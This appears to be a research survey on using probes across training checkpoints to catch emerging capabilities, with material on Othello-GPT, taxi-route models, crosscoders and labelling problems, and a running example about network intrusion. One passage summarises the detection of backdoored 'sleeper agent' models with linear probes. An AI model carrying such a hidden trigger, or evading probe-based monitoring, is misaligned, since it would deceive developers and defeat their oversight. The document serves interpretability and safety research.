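# Practical obstacles to tracking world-model probes during frontier training runs

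## What would it mean to track a world-model probe through a training run?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words and pieces of words (tokens), and computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its computations) so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Training includes no separate explanation of what the text is about, and researchers disagree about whether the network comes to represent the situations behind the words. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue against the sceptical view that a model only matches statistical patterns among words, on the grounds that the training objective tells us little about how a network meets it and that keeping track of entities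 and facts is often a good way to predict text.

In this debate, a world model is an internal representation of the state of whatever produced the data, and of how that state changes. The state might be the board position behind a list of chess moves, or the values of the variables in a program that produced a printout. If a network represents this state, the representation has to be somewhere in its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer for each token. Researchers usually look for it with a probe.

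### Probes and checkpoints

A probe is a small classifier (or a regressor, where the variable is a quantity) that researchers train to read one chosen property of the world, the target variable, from a model's activations. Take a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a disc occupies a certain square. The researcher runs the model on many inputs, saves the activation vector *h* that one layer computes for each of them, and attaches the correct answer, the ground truth, as a label. A linear probe for this variable is a logistic regression on the saved vectors:

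p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability of "yes", w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe changes w and b but not the model. For variables with more than two values, softmax replaces σ. A non-linear probe adds one or more hidden layers between h and the answer.

The researcher then tests the probe on examples that were not used to fit it. A held-out accuracy of 95% means that, for new inputs of the same kind, a weighted sum of the activations gives the right value 19 times in 20. The probe may be less accurate on inputs of a different kind.

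A frontier training run is the training of a developer's most capable model. It starts with pretraining on text, then goes on to fine-tuning on narrower sets of examples, such as good answers to instructions. It then moves to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions and training strengthens the ones that score well. During the run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, so anyone who has it can run inputs through it and probe it. Outsiders rarely have the checkpoints of frontier models, and academic work relies on public collections such as Pythia. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives these collections much of the credit for making systematic study of training trajectories possible.

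Tracking a probe through a training run means fixing a target variable and a set of labelled inputs, taking a reading at every checkpoint, and following how the readings change. Researchers can train the probe once and reuse it unchanged (a frozen probe) or train a new one at each checkpoint (a refitted probe).

### Othello-GPT

The standard example of a world-model probe concerns a finished network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, activation vectors of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. Its training data consisted of 20 million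 games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, with no board or rules included. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a second network still erred in only 0.02% of cases after training on data that excluded every game starting with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

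Othello is convenient because a short program can replay the moves and compute the exact board, so correct labels are easy to produce. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, for a reason the next section explains. A probe with one hidden layer, reading from the model's seventh layer, brought the error down to 1.7%.

This did not show whether the network used the board state that the probe had found, so the researchers edited that state. They picked a square, adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed, repeated the adjustment at each later layer, and let the network finish its computation. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If the network relies on its representation of the board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the edited board, even though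 its input still lists the original moves.

After the edits, the predicted moves closely matched the altered boards. Over 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed and spurious moves, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions scored against the same altered boards. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The unreachable positions are the more persuasive test because the network cannot have seen them in training.

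### What a probe score has to beat

An error rate of 1.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a probe could do with no world model to read. The simplest comparison is chance, which gives an error of 67% for three equally likely values. A majority baseline, which calls every Othello square empty, is stricter and is wrong 47% of the time. An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights is a stricter comparison still. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes reached errors of 25 to 26% on such a network, because random weights scramble the list of moves without destroying it, and a probe can still pick out a good deal about which squares the players have filled. Roughly half of the improvement over the majority baseline therefore does not come from training, and only the drop from about 25% to 1.7% still needs explaining.

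The probe may also learn the task itself. With enough parameters and labelled examples, a classifier can score highly by memorisation, using almost any input that preserves the identity of the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe can do this only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer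 scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

In another of their results, which bears more directly on tracking, linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Accuracy and selectivity could presumably rank two checkpoints in opposite orders too, and a plot of accuracy alone would not show this.

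*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects to how Hewitt and Liang build the labels for their control tasks. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control gives it the same tag every time, which makes the task rather trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that accuracy on the random labels drops substantially when the probe reads an untrained network, so the control score must depend on the representation as well as on the probe. Because the representation changes during training, researchers would have to measure the control score again at each checkpoint.

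Recent work matches the control to the shortcut that a probe might take. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a preprint on networks trained to follow the state of simple formal systems, gives each input sequence the full series of labels from another sequence. Probes trained on these shuffled labels stayed at the baseline, about 50% for tracking whether a running count is odd or even, while the real probes came within 0.03 points of 100%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), another preprint, studies probes that predict success from the activations of two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Such a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the model was and predicting the typical success rate for that position, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average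 of 0.28 and 0.26 in AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

### Decodable, used, able

If a score survives all these comparisons, the variable is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it above a stated baseline. Separate evidence is needed to show that the model uses the variable to compute its output, and to show that it can do the task for which the variable matters, but writers on world models often infer one or the other from decodability. Othello-GPT is unusual in having all three kinds of evidence: the probe errors for decodability, the editing experiment for use, and the rate of illegal moves for ability. Li and colleagues also trained a version on the much smaller record of human championship games, which together with the untrained network gives something like a crude trajectory.

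| Version of Othello-GPT | Lowest error of a non-linear probe | Illegal top predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.4% | 93.29% |
| Trained on championship games | 9.4% | 5.17% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 1.7% | 0.01% |

Decodability and ability rise together here, but these are separate networks with different training data, so we can't tell from them which of the two improves first. Decodability also doesn't guarantee ability. The network in the top row almost never produces a legal move, yet the board is clearly decodable from it when judged against the majority baseline.

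It is harder to show that a model uses information than to show that a probe can decode it. A layer may carry information that no later layer uses, which Barez and colleagues describe as possibly "leftover" from earlier processing. Amnesic probing tests for use by removing the direction the probe found from the activations and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does, the information mattered. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the variable may be present in a form the probe cannot decode. Probe accuracy also doesn't measure ability, because a model might track the board accurately and still choose bad moves, or choose good ones by a method that involves no variable the researcher thought of.

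A probe can be a reliable detector even when no one knows whether the model uses the direction it reads. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) detected "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. A linear probe built from a few generic pairs of prompts, containing neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. But this was detection in a finished model. During a training run, a rise in decodability now has to predict an ability later, and a correlation with no causal basis seems unlikely to survive thousands of further weight updates. Barez and colleagues consider probes appropriate for early detection and triage, but not for verdicts on safety. On that view, a rise in decodability is a reason to run further tests on a checkpoint, not a substitute for them.

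### The case for probing during training

The proposal comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal workings of neural networks produce their behaviour. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list predicting the capabilities that arise during training or fine-tuning among the field's unsolved problems in their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hope that a better understanding of how mechanisms form would help developers foresee when a capability will appear.

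Two research agendas pursue this more directly. Developmental interpretability (Hoogland and colleagues, 2023) studies the stages through which a network's internal structure forms, and its methods include applying probes across checkpoints. Interpretability Across Time, from Biderman and colleagues, aims to forecast the course of training and change it before an unwanted behaviour develops. A survey by Barez and colleagues, with Biderman among its senior advisors, mentions a simple probe as a possible early-warning signal within this second agenda.

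Tracking a probe through training might reveal a capability before it shows up in the model's performance. A model's average prediction error falls smoothly over a run, but its performance on a particular task can stay flat for a long time and then jump. If a little extra training can bring a new capability, an evaluation that finds nothing dangerous in today's checkpoint gives limited assurance about next week's. The internal mechanisms behind the capability may form gradually during the flat stretch, as researchers have observed in small networks that learn modular arithmetic, and a suitable probe might detect them. World-model variables look promising to probe because many worrying capabilities seem to require tracking a changing state. An agent breaking into a computer network, for example, must remember which machines it already controls.

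Schaeffer and colleagues, however, argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, because the model improves steadily but the score does not rise until the answer is exactly right. In those cases, a finer behavioural measure would show the same gradual rise as a probe, with less effort. Barez and colleagues accept this for some reported cases but note that other studies find sharp transitions in continuous measures too. The case for probes is therefore strongest for capabilities that no partial score on the task reveals in advance.

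Li and colleagues knew which variable to look for, had perfect labels, and examined a tiny network that had stopped changing, and nobody stood to gain from a particular reading. None of these conditions holds for a frontier run. To be useful there, an indicator would have to measure the right variable, which developers would have to choose before the capability exists and label correctly. Its readings would have to be comparable across checkpoints. It would have to rise before the behaviour appears, with enough lead time (the training steps between alarm and behaviour) for someone to respond, and rarely give a false alarm (an alarm in a run where the capability never appears). Developers would have to be able to afford it. It would also have to stay informative once the model is trained against the probe, or once a company has to report the result to a regulator. The following sections take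 these requirements in turn.

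## How can developers choose what to probe for before a capability exists?

A probe's score depends on the variable its designer chose. If a network holds the same information in a different form, the score can stay low. Othello-GPT is the clearest known case.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Li and colleagues labelled every square black, white or empty, and their linear probes did badly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same network but relabelled the squares from the point of view of the player about to move, as "mine", "yours" or empty. A linear probe for black, white and empty was wrong on 25% of squares at its best layer, while one for mine, yours and empty was wrong on 0.4%.

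A little algebra explains the gap. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then

c = t × m

Othello-GPT's activations contain m along a fixed direction. Colour is the product of m and t, which a linear probe cannot compute because it can only add multiples of the two. A probe with a hidden layer can approximate the product, which is presumably why Li and colleagues' non-linear probes succeeded. Averaged over a game, about half of the squares hold a disc, so a probe that recognised all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong on roughly a quarter of the board. The linear colour probe's actual error is close to this, which fits the explanation.

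Editing the activations also supports the new labels. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, whereas Li and colleagues had needed several rounds of gradient descent. Compared with the altered board, the network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors per position, slightly fewer than with the older method.

If someone had tracked a linear colour probe through Othello-GPT's training, its accuracy would probably have levelled off near 75% while the network went on to learn the whole board. They would naturally have concluded that the network was failing to track the discs, when the problem was their choice of variable. This would have happened even in a world of 64 squares with exact rules and perfect labels. Fitting a non-linear probe alongside the linear one offers some protection. In Othello-GPT, the non-linear probe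 reached 98.7% on the colour labels, and such a wide gap suggests that a better variable may exist. But a probe with a hidden layer can also learn the task itself, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed, so the gap is a reason to look for another variable but doesn't prove that one exists.

Even a probe for the right form of the board can miss part of what the network computes. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for which discs the latest move had flipped. Describing a position doesn't require this variable, yet editing it changed the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network also often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became decodable. The board still affected its predictions late in the game, but a simpler computation apparently ran alongside it.

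### State and the rules by which it changes

A world model includes how the state changes, and a network might represent the current state well but the changes badly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for this that uses only a model's outputs. The test applies to worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. In such a world, two histories that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations, and two that lead to different states differ in at least one continuation, though perhaps only many steps later.

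The test measures compression and distinction. For compression, the researchers take two histories that end in the same state and check whether every continuation the model accepts after one is also accepted after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives each step a probability above 1%. The compression score is, in effect, the share of pairs with no disagreement. For distinction, the researchers take two histories that end in different states and compute the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after only the first history. Precision is the share of the shortest continuations the model accepts after only the first history that are in fact legal after only the first.

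Checking only whether single moves are legal would often miss a model's failure to track the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows where players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The researchers trained networks of 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters on three kinds of route, then trained a linear probe to read the taxi's current intersection.

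| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with noise | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models look excellent by the first two measures. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. This weakness made the models less reliable when some of their turns were changed. The model trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99% of the time, but only 6% of the time when the researchers replaced a tenth of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The random-walk model still produced valid routes about half the time with three quarters of its turns replaced.

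In the preprint *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute what the incoherent map means. They found an accurate map inside the random-walk model, which they call TaxiGPT. A probe could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The model also represented streets. When the researchers injected the direction for one intersection and fed in a legal move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew the most on 76.6% of streets. They argue that the model errs in locating its position on this map. Its thousands of intersection directions overlap because they share a small part of the activation space. On long rides far from the goal, the signal for the true position weakens until a wrong intersection can have a stronger one. Removing the interference cut the probability the model assigned to illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the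 type of failure.

In all 146 pairs of routes inspected from the compression test, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away without changing the routes lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, although the decoded positions were still almost always right. This is strong evidence that a low compression score can reflect a difficult ride rather than an inaccurate map, but it covers only the random-walk model. The models trained on shortest paths scored far lower on both halves of the test, and nobody has yet shown that they contain an accurate map.

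Probes decoded position with at least 91% accuracy in models that could no longer navigate reliably after a few detours, so a probe for position alone would have given a misleading picture of their ability to navigate. Beckmann and colleagues also followed several indicators through one training run, and found that representations of legal moves and of the direction to the goal matured before precise localisation did. The date at which "the world model" appears therefore depends on which part of it the researcher measures.

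Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried to avoid depending on the form of the variable. They fine-tuned a model repeatedly on small artificial datasets and checked whether it treated inputs from the same state alike. This works equally well whether pieces are labelled black and white or mine and yours, because the test depends only on which inputs share a state. Their model of planetary orbits predicted trajectories accurately, but after fine-tuning on forces it produced force laws that bore no resemblance to Newton's. The researcher still has to define the states beforehand, which is most of the difficulty when a capability is unfamiliar.

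### Why a success probe has nothing to learn from

It might seem simpler to skip the world altogether and train a probe to predict whether the model will succeed at the task. The success probes described in the last section did this for open models that already solved a fair share of their problems. Before a capability appears, there are no successes, and the method breaks down in a way that is easy to see from the equation for a linear probe. If every attempt has the label "failure", the training loss over attempts k is

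L = −Σ log(1 − σ(w · hₖ + b))

and it falls towards zero as b becomes more and more negative, whatever the activations hₖ contain. The best probe simply answers "no" every time. Its weights w point nowhere in particular, and AUROC is undefined because there are no positive cases to rank.

A handful of successes hardly helps a developer train a probe. If a checkpoint succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, collecting 200 positive examples takes about two million attempts, each of which may be a long sequence of actions. By then, the developer has already observed the capability directly.

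If a checkpoint cannot yet do a task, researchers could run it on transcripts of a human expert or a stronger model completing the task, mixed with failed attempts, and train a probe on the resulting activations. The probe may well separate good attempts from bad ones, but it measures whether the checkpoint's activations distinguish competent work by others, and someone who reads chess games can often see who is winning long before they are able to win. Researchers could also train a probe on success at easier versions of the task. This assumes that the direction that predicts success on one step also predicts success on ten, which would need testing in a model that can already do both.

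Developers can build probes for the state of the world before a model has the capability in question. A researcher can simulate a situation in which an attacker holds a certain password, label it correctly, and show it to a checkpoint that could never have obtained the password itself. This is probably the best argument for probing for world-model variables rather than success, though someone still has to choose the variables.

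### Candidate variables for a network intrusion

Some variables are easy to name even when a checkpoint cannot yet carry out a multi-step intrusion, in which an attacker gains access to one machine and uses it to reach others. A human attacker has to track which machines are reachable from the ones already under control, which credentials they have and which accounts those open, what level of access each account gives, and whether the defenders have noticed anything. Any security specialist would produce a similar list.

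How a model will represent each variable is less obvious. It could represent reachability as a property of a pair of machines, as a property of one machine relative to the attacker's current position (like "mine" and "yours" in Othello), or in terms of the available actions. Toy models give some support for the last option. In TaxiGPT, intersections that allow the same moves have more similar representations than intersections that are close together on the map. Vafa et al. (2025) also found that Othello models generalised according to the set of legal next moves instead of the full board. If language models represent computer networks in the same way, a probe for "what can be done from here" could score well at a checkpoint where a probe for "which machine is this" scores poorly.

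Other variables might matter even though nobody has thought to list them. The toy models again suggest what these could look like, because researchers found several of the variables in those models only by studying the trained network. The right-hand column below is conjecture.

| Variable found in a trained network | What it encodes or controls | Possible counterpart in an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
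| "Flipped" (Othello-GPT) | Which discs the latest move turned over | What the latest command changed |
| "Goal compass" (TaxiGPT) | The direction from here to the destination | Whether a step leads closer to the target machine |
| "Commit-to-goal" (TaxiGPT) | How directly a route heads for the destination | Whether to go on exploring or make for the target |
| "Give-up" (TaxiGPT) | Stopping, late in a ride that is still far from its goal | Whether to abandon a long attempt |

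Only the first row concerns the state of the world in the ordinary sense. The others concern the model's progress and persistence, which a list of machines and credentials would omit, but they can determine whether a model succeeds. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the goal compass, TaxiGPT still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. By analogy, a model could represent a network accurately for much of its training but become a capable intruder only when it developed something like the compass. The accuracy of probes for the network's state would have stopped rising well before then.

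### Threat models and smaller models

The list of machines and credentials came from a threat model, which describes who might attack what and by which steps. Starting there guarantees that the variables have some connection to the harm, and lets developers fix them in writing before the run. It also limits the variables to a human account of how the task is done. Most of them also matter in legitimate work. Network administrators track reachability and access rights, so these readings should rise in any model that learns to administer networks, whether or not it can break into one. The combination of state, goal and persistence would be more specific to intrusion, but it is the part of a threat model least likely to be spelled out in a form that a probe can read.

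A developer could instead find out which variables a smaller model uses, then probe for the same ones in the larger run. This depends on different models learning similar variables, as they seem to in Othello. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and fitted linear maps between their final-layer representations. The models' board features were highly similar, despite differences in design and size.

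The result is encouraging for choosing variables, but it doesn't let developers reuse the probe itself, because the representations matched only after the researchers fitted a map between them. All seven models also learned the same closed game, mostly from the same lists of moves. It is much less clear that models of different sizes would share variables in an open-ended task that can be done in many ways. A more serious problem is that some capabilities will appear only in the larger model. If the smaller model can't carry out an intrusion, it may lack the variable that the larger model's success depends on, and studying it will turn up only the familiar variables on the list.

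Training the small model specifically on intrusions would supply the missing behaviour, but the model might then rely on shortcuts suited to a narrow range of examples. Vafa and colleagues' taxi models illustrate this risk. With the same map and type of network, the compression score was 0.10 for models trained on one kind of route and 0.50 for those trained on another, although model size also differed. The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a score of 0.71 on the random-walk data for a network that also learned to predict its own next internal state.

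### Features without labels

Researchers can also postpone choosing a variable and let an algorithm, usually a sparse autoencoder, propose candidates. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. A person or another language model then looks at the passages where a feature is most active and names it, for example "plural nouns".

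Features would be hard to track with a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, because feature 500 in one dictionary may be unrelated to feature 500 in the next. Matching them afterwards is also unreliable, because even dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different features (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026). A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning a single dictionary for several checkpoints.

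To build one, researchers choose a layer and a set of checkpoints, and run the same text through all of them. Write a^θ(x) for the activations of checkpoint θ on token x. The crosscoder first combines the activations of every checkpoint into one shared list of feature strengths:

f(x) = σ(Σ_θ W_enc^θ a^θ(x) + b_enc)

Here σ is a function that sets weak values to zero, unlike the logistic σ of the probe. From this list, a separate decoder for each checkpoint reconstructs that checkpoint's activations:

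â^θ(x) = W_dec^θ f(x) + b_dec^θ

Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstructions accurate, and adds a penalty that grows with each active feature's strength multiplied by the length of its decoder vector, ‖W_dec,i^θ‖. If feature i doesn't help reconstruct an early checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its vector there to nearly zero. The vector's length at successive checkpoints therefore shows how the feature grows and declines, without a label for what the feature means.

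*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The study used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints from a run of 143,000 steps, including all 20 before step 10,000. Some features existed from the random start and slowly decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while features that continue a repeated pattern arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.31 over 100 features).

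Ge and colleagues also trained linear probes at every checkpoint to predict whether each feature in a small dictionary was active. The probes' errors fell as the features' decoder vectors grew, with an average correlation of −0.87. The vector's length is therefore a fair stand-in for decodability. They also showed that a few dozen features accounted for most of the smaller model's performance on simple tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the intervening phrase. They describe the simplicity of these tasks as a limitation of the work, which they presented at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

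In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025, later published at ACL 2026), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut studied when individual features come to matter for grammar. They compared two or three checkpoints at a time from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would change the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. They then divided the size of that effect at one checkpoint by its total across all the checkpoints compared, so a feature with a value of 1 for a checkpoint matters only at that checkpoint.

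In Pythia, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. After 1 billion tokens, many of the features that supported the task detected word fragments, such as the ending "-ans" in "vans". A feature for plural nouns for people had appeared by 4 billion tokens, and one for prepositions by 286 billion, although accuracy barely changed between those two points. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, detectors for single languages gradually gave way to shared ones, though Hindi and Arabic overlapped least with the other languages.

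### Foresight and hindsight

These precursors would have been hard to recognise in advance. Someone reading the dictionary after 1 billion tokens could have labelled the "-ans" feature correctly without recognising it as the start of grammatical agreement. Bayazit and colleagues picked it out because they had sentences with known right and wrong answers and could measure which features helped. They had also chosen their checkpoints based on where accuracy had already jumped. An early sign of intrusion skill might look just as unremarkable, perhaps a feature for a certain kind of error message, and before the first successful intrusion developers would have few correct actions to measure its effect against.

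The number of features is also an obstacle, though a smaller one. The largest dictionary that Ge and colleagues trained has 98,304 features, for one layer of a very small model. Reviewing each for one minute would take more than 1,600 hours. Language models can write the descriptions much faster, and Ge and colleagues used one to rate how complex their features were. But an accurate description of what activates a feature does not reveal what the feature will later help the model do. Ge and colleagues found the feature types whose timing they report by using rules written for types that earlier research had already described.

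The crosscoder also relies on hindsight, because its shared feature strengths f(x) are a sum over all the checkpoints, including the last. During a live run the later checkpoints do not exist yet, so a developer would have to fit a new crosscoder as each one arrived, and would again face the problem of matching one dictionary to the next. A feature that the finished crosscoder traces back to step 1,000 may not have stood out in a crosscoder fitted at that step.

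There is some evidence that early activity can indicate which features will be important. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), a preprint on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, identifies about 50 features around which the rest of the representation is organised. In 4 of 5 cases, the pattern of when features were active at the onset of training distinguished future members of this group from other features. However, this only helps predict a feature's place in the model's structure, not whether the feature will be used for translation or intrusion.

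A developer could use one training run to choose what to probe for in the next. Once a finished model has the capability, researchers can trace the relevant features back through its checkpoints, note which of them grew before the behaviour appeared, and look for their counterparts while training the successor. Neither crosscoder study tested whether features from one run could predict a capability's emergence in another. Even if they could, the list would come too late to warn the developers of the first model with the capability, who most need the warning.

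## Where do correct labels come from in open-ended domains?

A developer who has chosen the variables to track in a network intrusion, such as which machines the attacker can reach and whether the defenders have noticed anything, still needs labeled data. Training and scoring a probe for one of these variables takes hundreds or thousands of inputs labeled with the correct value. Li and colleagues could generate such labels for Othello with a short program. No such program exists for most of the variables that matter in a frontier run, and each substitute has drawbacks.

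| Source of the label | Example of a variable | What the researcher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A game engine | Whose disc is on a square | Resemblance to real tasks |
| Running a program | The final value of a variable in a script | Assurance that the answer isn't also visible in the text |
| Facts declared in the prompt | Which job the text assigns to which worker | Any need for the model to compute the answer |
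| An expert | Whether an attacker could reach a machine, judging from its logs | Exactness, since experts err and disagree (and charge for their time) |
| Another language model | Whether an agent's latest step serves a hidden aim | Independence, since two models can make the same mistake |
| No agreed source | Whether a false statement was an attempt to deceive | A correct answer that everyone accepts |

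Game engines, executed programs and declared facts give labels that are correct by construction, but a probe might match them without a model of the situation. When people or language models supply the labels, that problem remains and some labels are also wrong. Labels for the same variable can come from different sources. In a simulated computer network, the simulator records exactly which machines the attacker can reach, but in a real incident someone has to work this out from the logs.

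### Values that a program computes

In their preprint *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) mostly study facts declared in the prompt. Their prompts assign a job to each of several entities, add some distracting text, and ask for one entity's job. They draw new pairs for every trial, so labeling them correctly takes no extra work, but the answer appears in the prompt a few lines above the question. They therefore also probed for computed state, a value that a program produces and the prompt does not contain.

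For one of these tests, they ran the standard solutions to two sets of Python exercises and recorded the final value of a variable. Guessing among all the values in the vocabulary is right 10% of the time. In three of the four code models tested, the probes were right on roughly 28% to 37% of trials, or 2.8 to 3.7 times this baseline, well above the twofold threshold set in advance. But a typical prompt displays only about three candidate values, and guessing among those is right about 31% of the time. The probes scored 0.9 to 1.2 times this stricter baseline, and the 95% confidence interval for every model included it. The one hint that the probes track the variable's value is that they matched the executed value more often than the most recent one (0.25 against 0.12).

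The result was plainer in the Boxes task, where a text lists the contents of several boxes and then describes changes to them. Probes decoded the contents first listed with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the current contents with an accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.29.

Another test used CRUXEval-O, a benchmark in which a model has to predict the output of a short Python function. Ravulapalli and Chadha looked only at trials where the model's answer was wrong, because on correct trials the activations also contain the answer the model is about to give, and a probe could simply pick that up. But the four models made only 7 to 12 errors each, and the planned minimum was 40. If a probe is right on five of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 19% to 81%. The test established no effect in any model, but it could hardly have done so with so few errors, and Ravulapalli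 and Chadha treat it as underpowered. More capable models would make even fewer errors. At the position where the answer belongs, the probes decoded the function's input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance and its output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times chance.

The method can, in some conditions, detect a value the model had to work out. The paper's best evidence is a positive control in which six models had to follow a variable through a Python program, and the variable's final value was not stated in the prompt. On trials where the model answered wrongly, the probe recovered the correct value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the stricter baseline. The result is less encouraging for using probes as an early indicator, because the probe did not beat the model's own output scores in any of the six models. The correct value was often the model's second choice, so a researcher could have found it by ranking the model's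 candidate answers.

### How a probe can score well by copying

In a transformer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later positions. If a text says the key is in box 3, information about "box 3" can reach the activations at a later question about the key, where a linear probe can detect it. This can happen even if the model keeps no record of what has happened to the key since.

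Whether this matters depends on how often things change. Suppose the text moves the object in 20% of the examples. A probe that always names the original box scores close to zero on those examples but is right on the other 80%. If the model gets better during training at finding the original sentence, the probe's overall score will climb towards 80%, and the curve will look as though the model were learning to track objects.

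A researcher can therefore distinguish tracking from copying by scoring the changed cases separately, if the dataset contains enough of them. In an intrusion log, these are cases where a password appears early and an administrator later revokes it, or where a machine drops off the network after the attacker has scanned it. Ordinary logs may contain few such cases, and an annotator who labels each log as a whole won't mark where they occur.

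### Harmfulness in an untrained network

A probe can pick up a surface cue other than the answer itself. In an exploratory study that has not been peer reviewed, researchers tracked directions for harmfulness through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from its random starting weights to the finished assistant. They took harmful prompts in seven categories, including violence, hate speech and privacy violation, from one public dataset, and harmless prompts from another. At each checkpoint, they averaged the activation vectors for each group and used the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one as a linear probe.

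On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the AUROC was very high near the start of training, before the model had learned what any of the words meant. Each prompt's label matched the dataset it came from, so the probe could score well by detecting any difference between the two datasets, including vocabulary. To check this, the researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words with the same meaning. In some categories, the early AUROC fell from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum even in the untrained network, so another cue must have survived the rewriting.

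Some of the new datasets gave a better picture. The most convincing test paired harmful prompts with benign versions that kept the same sentence structure. The AUROC began near chance and rose over training, roughly as one would expect if the model were learning the concept. When the benign versions also differed in phrasing and structure, the AUROC was again high early in training. For the same checkpoints, the curve was either flat near the ceiling or rising, depending on how closely the benign prompts resembled the harmful ones.

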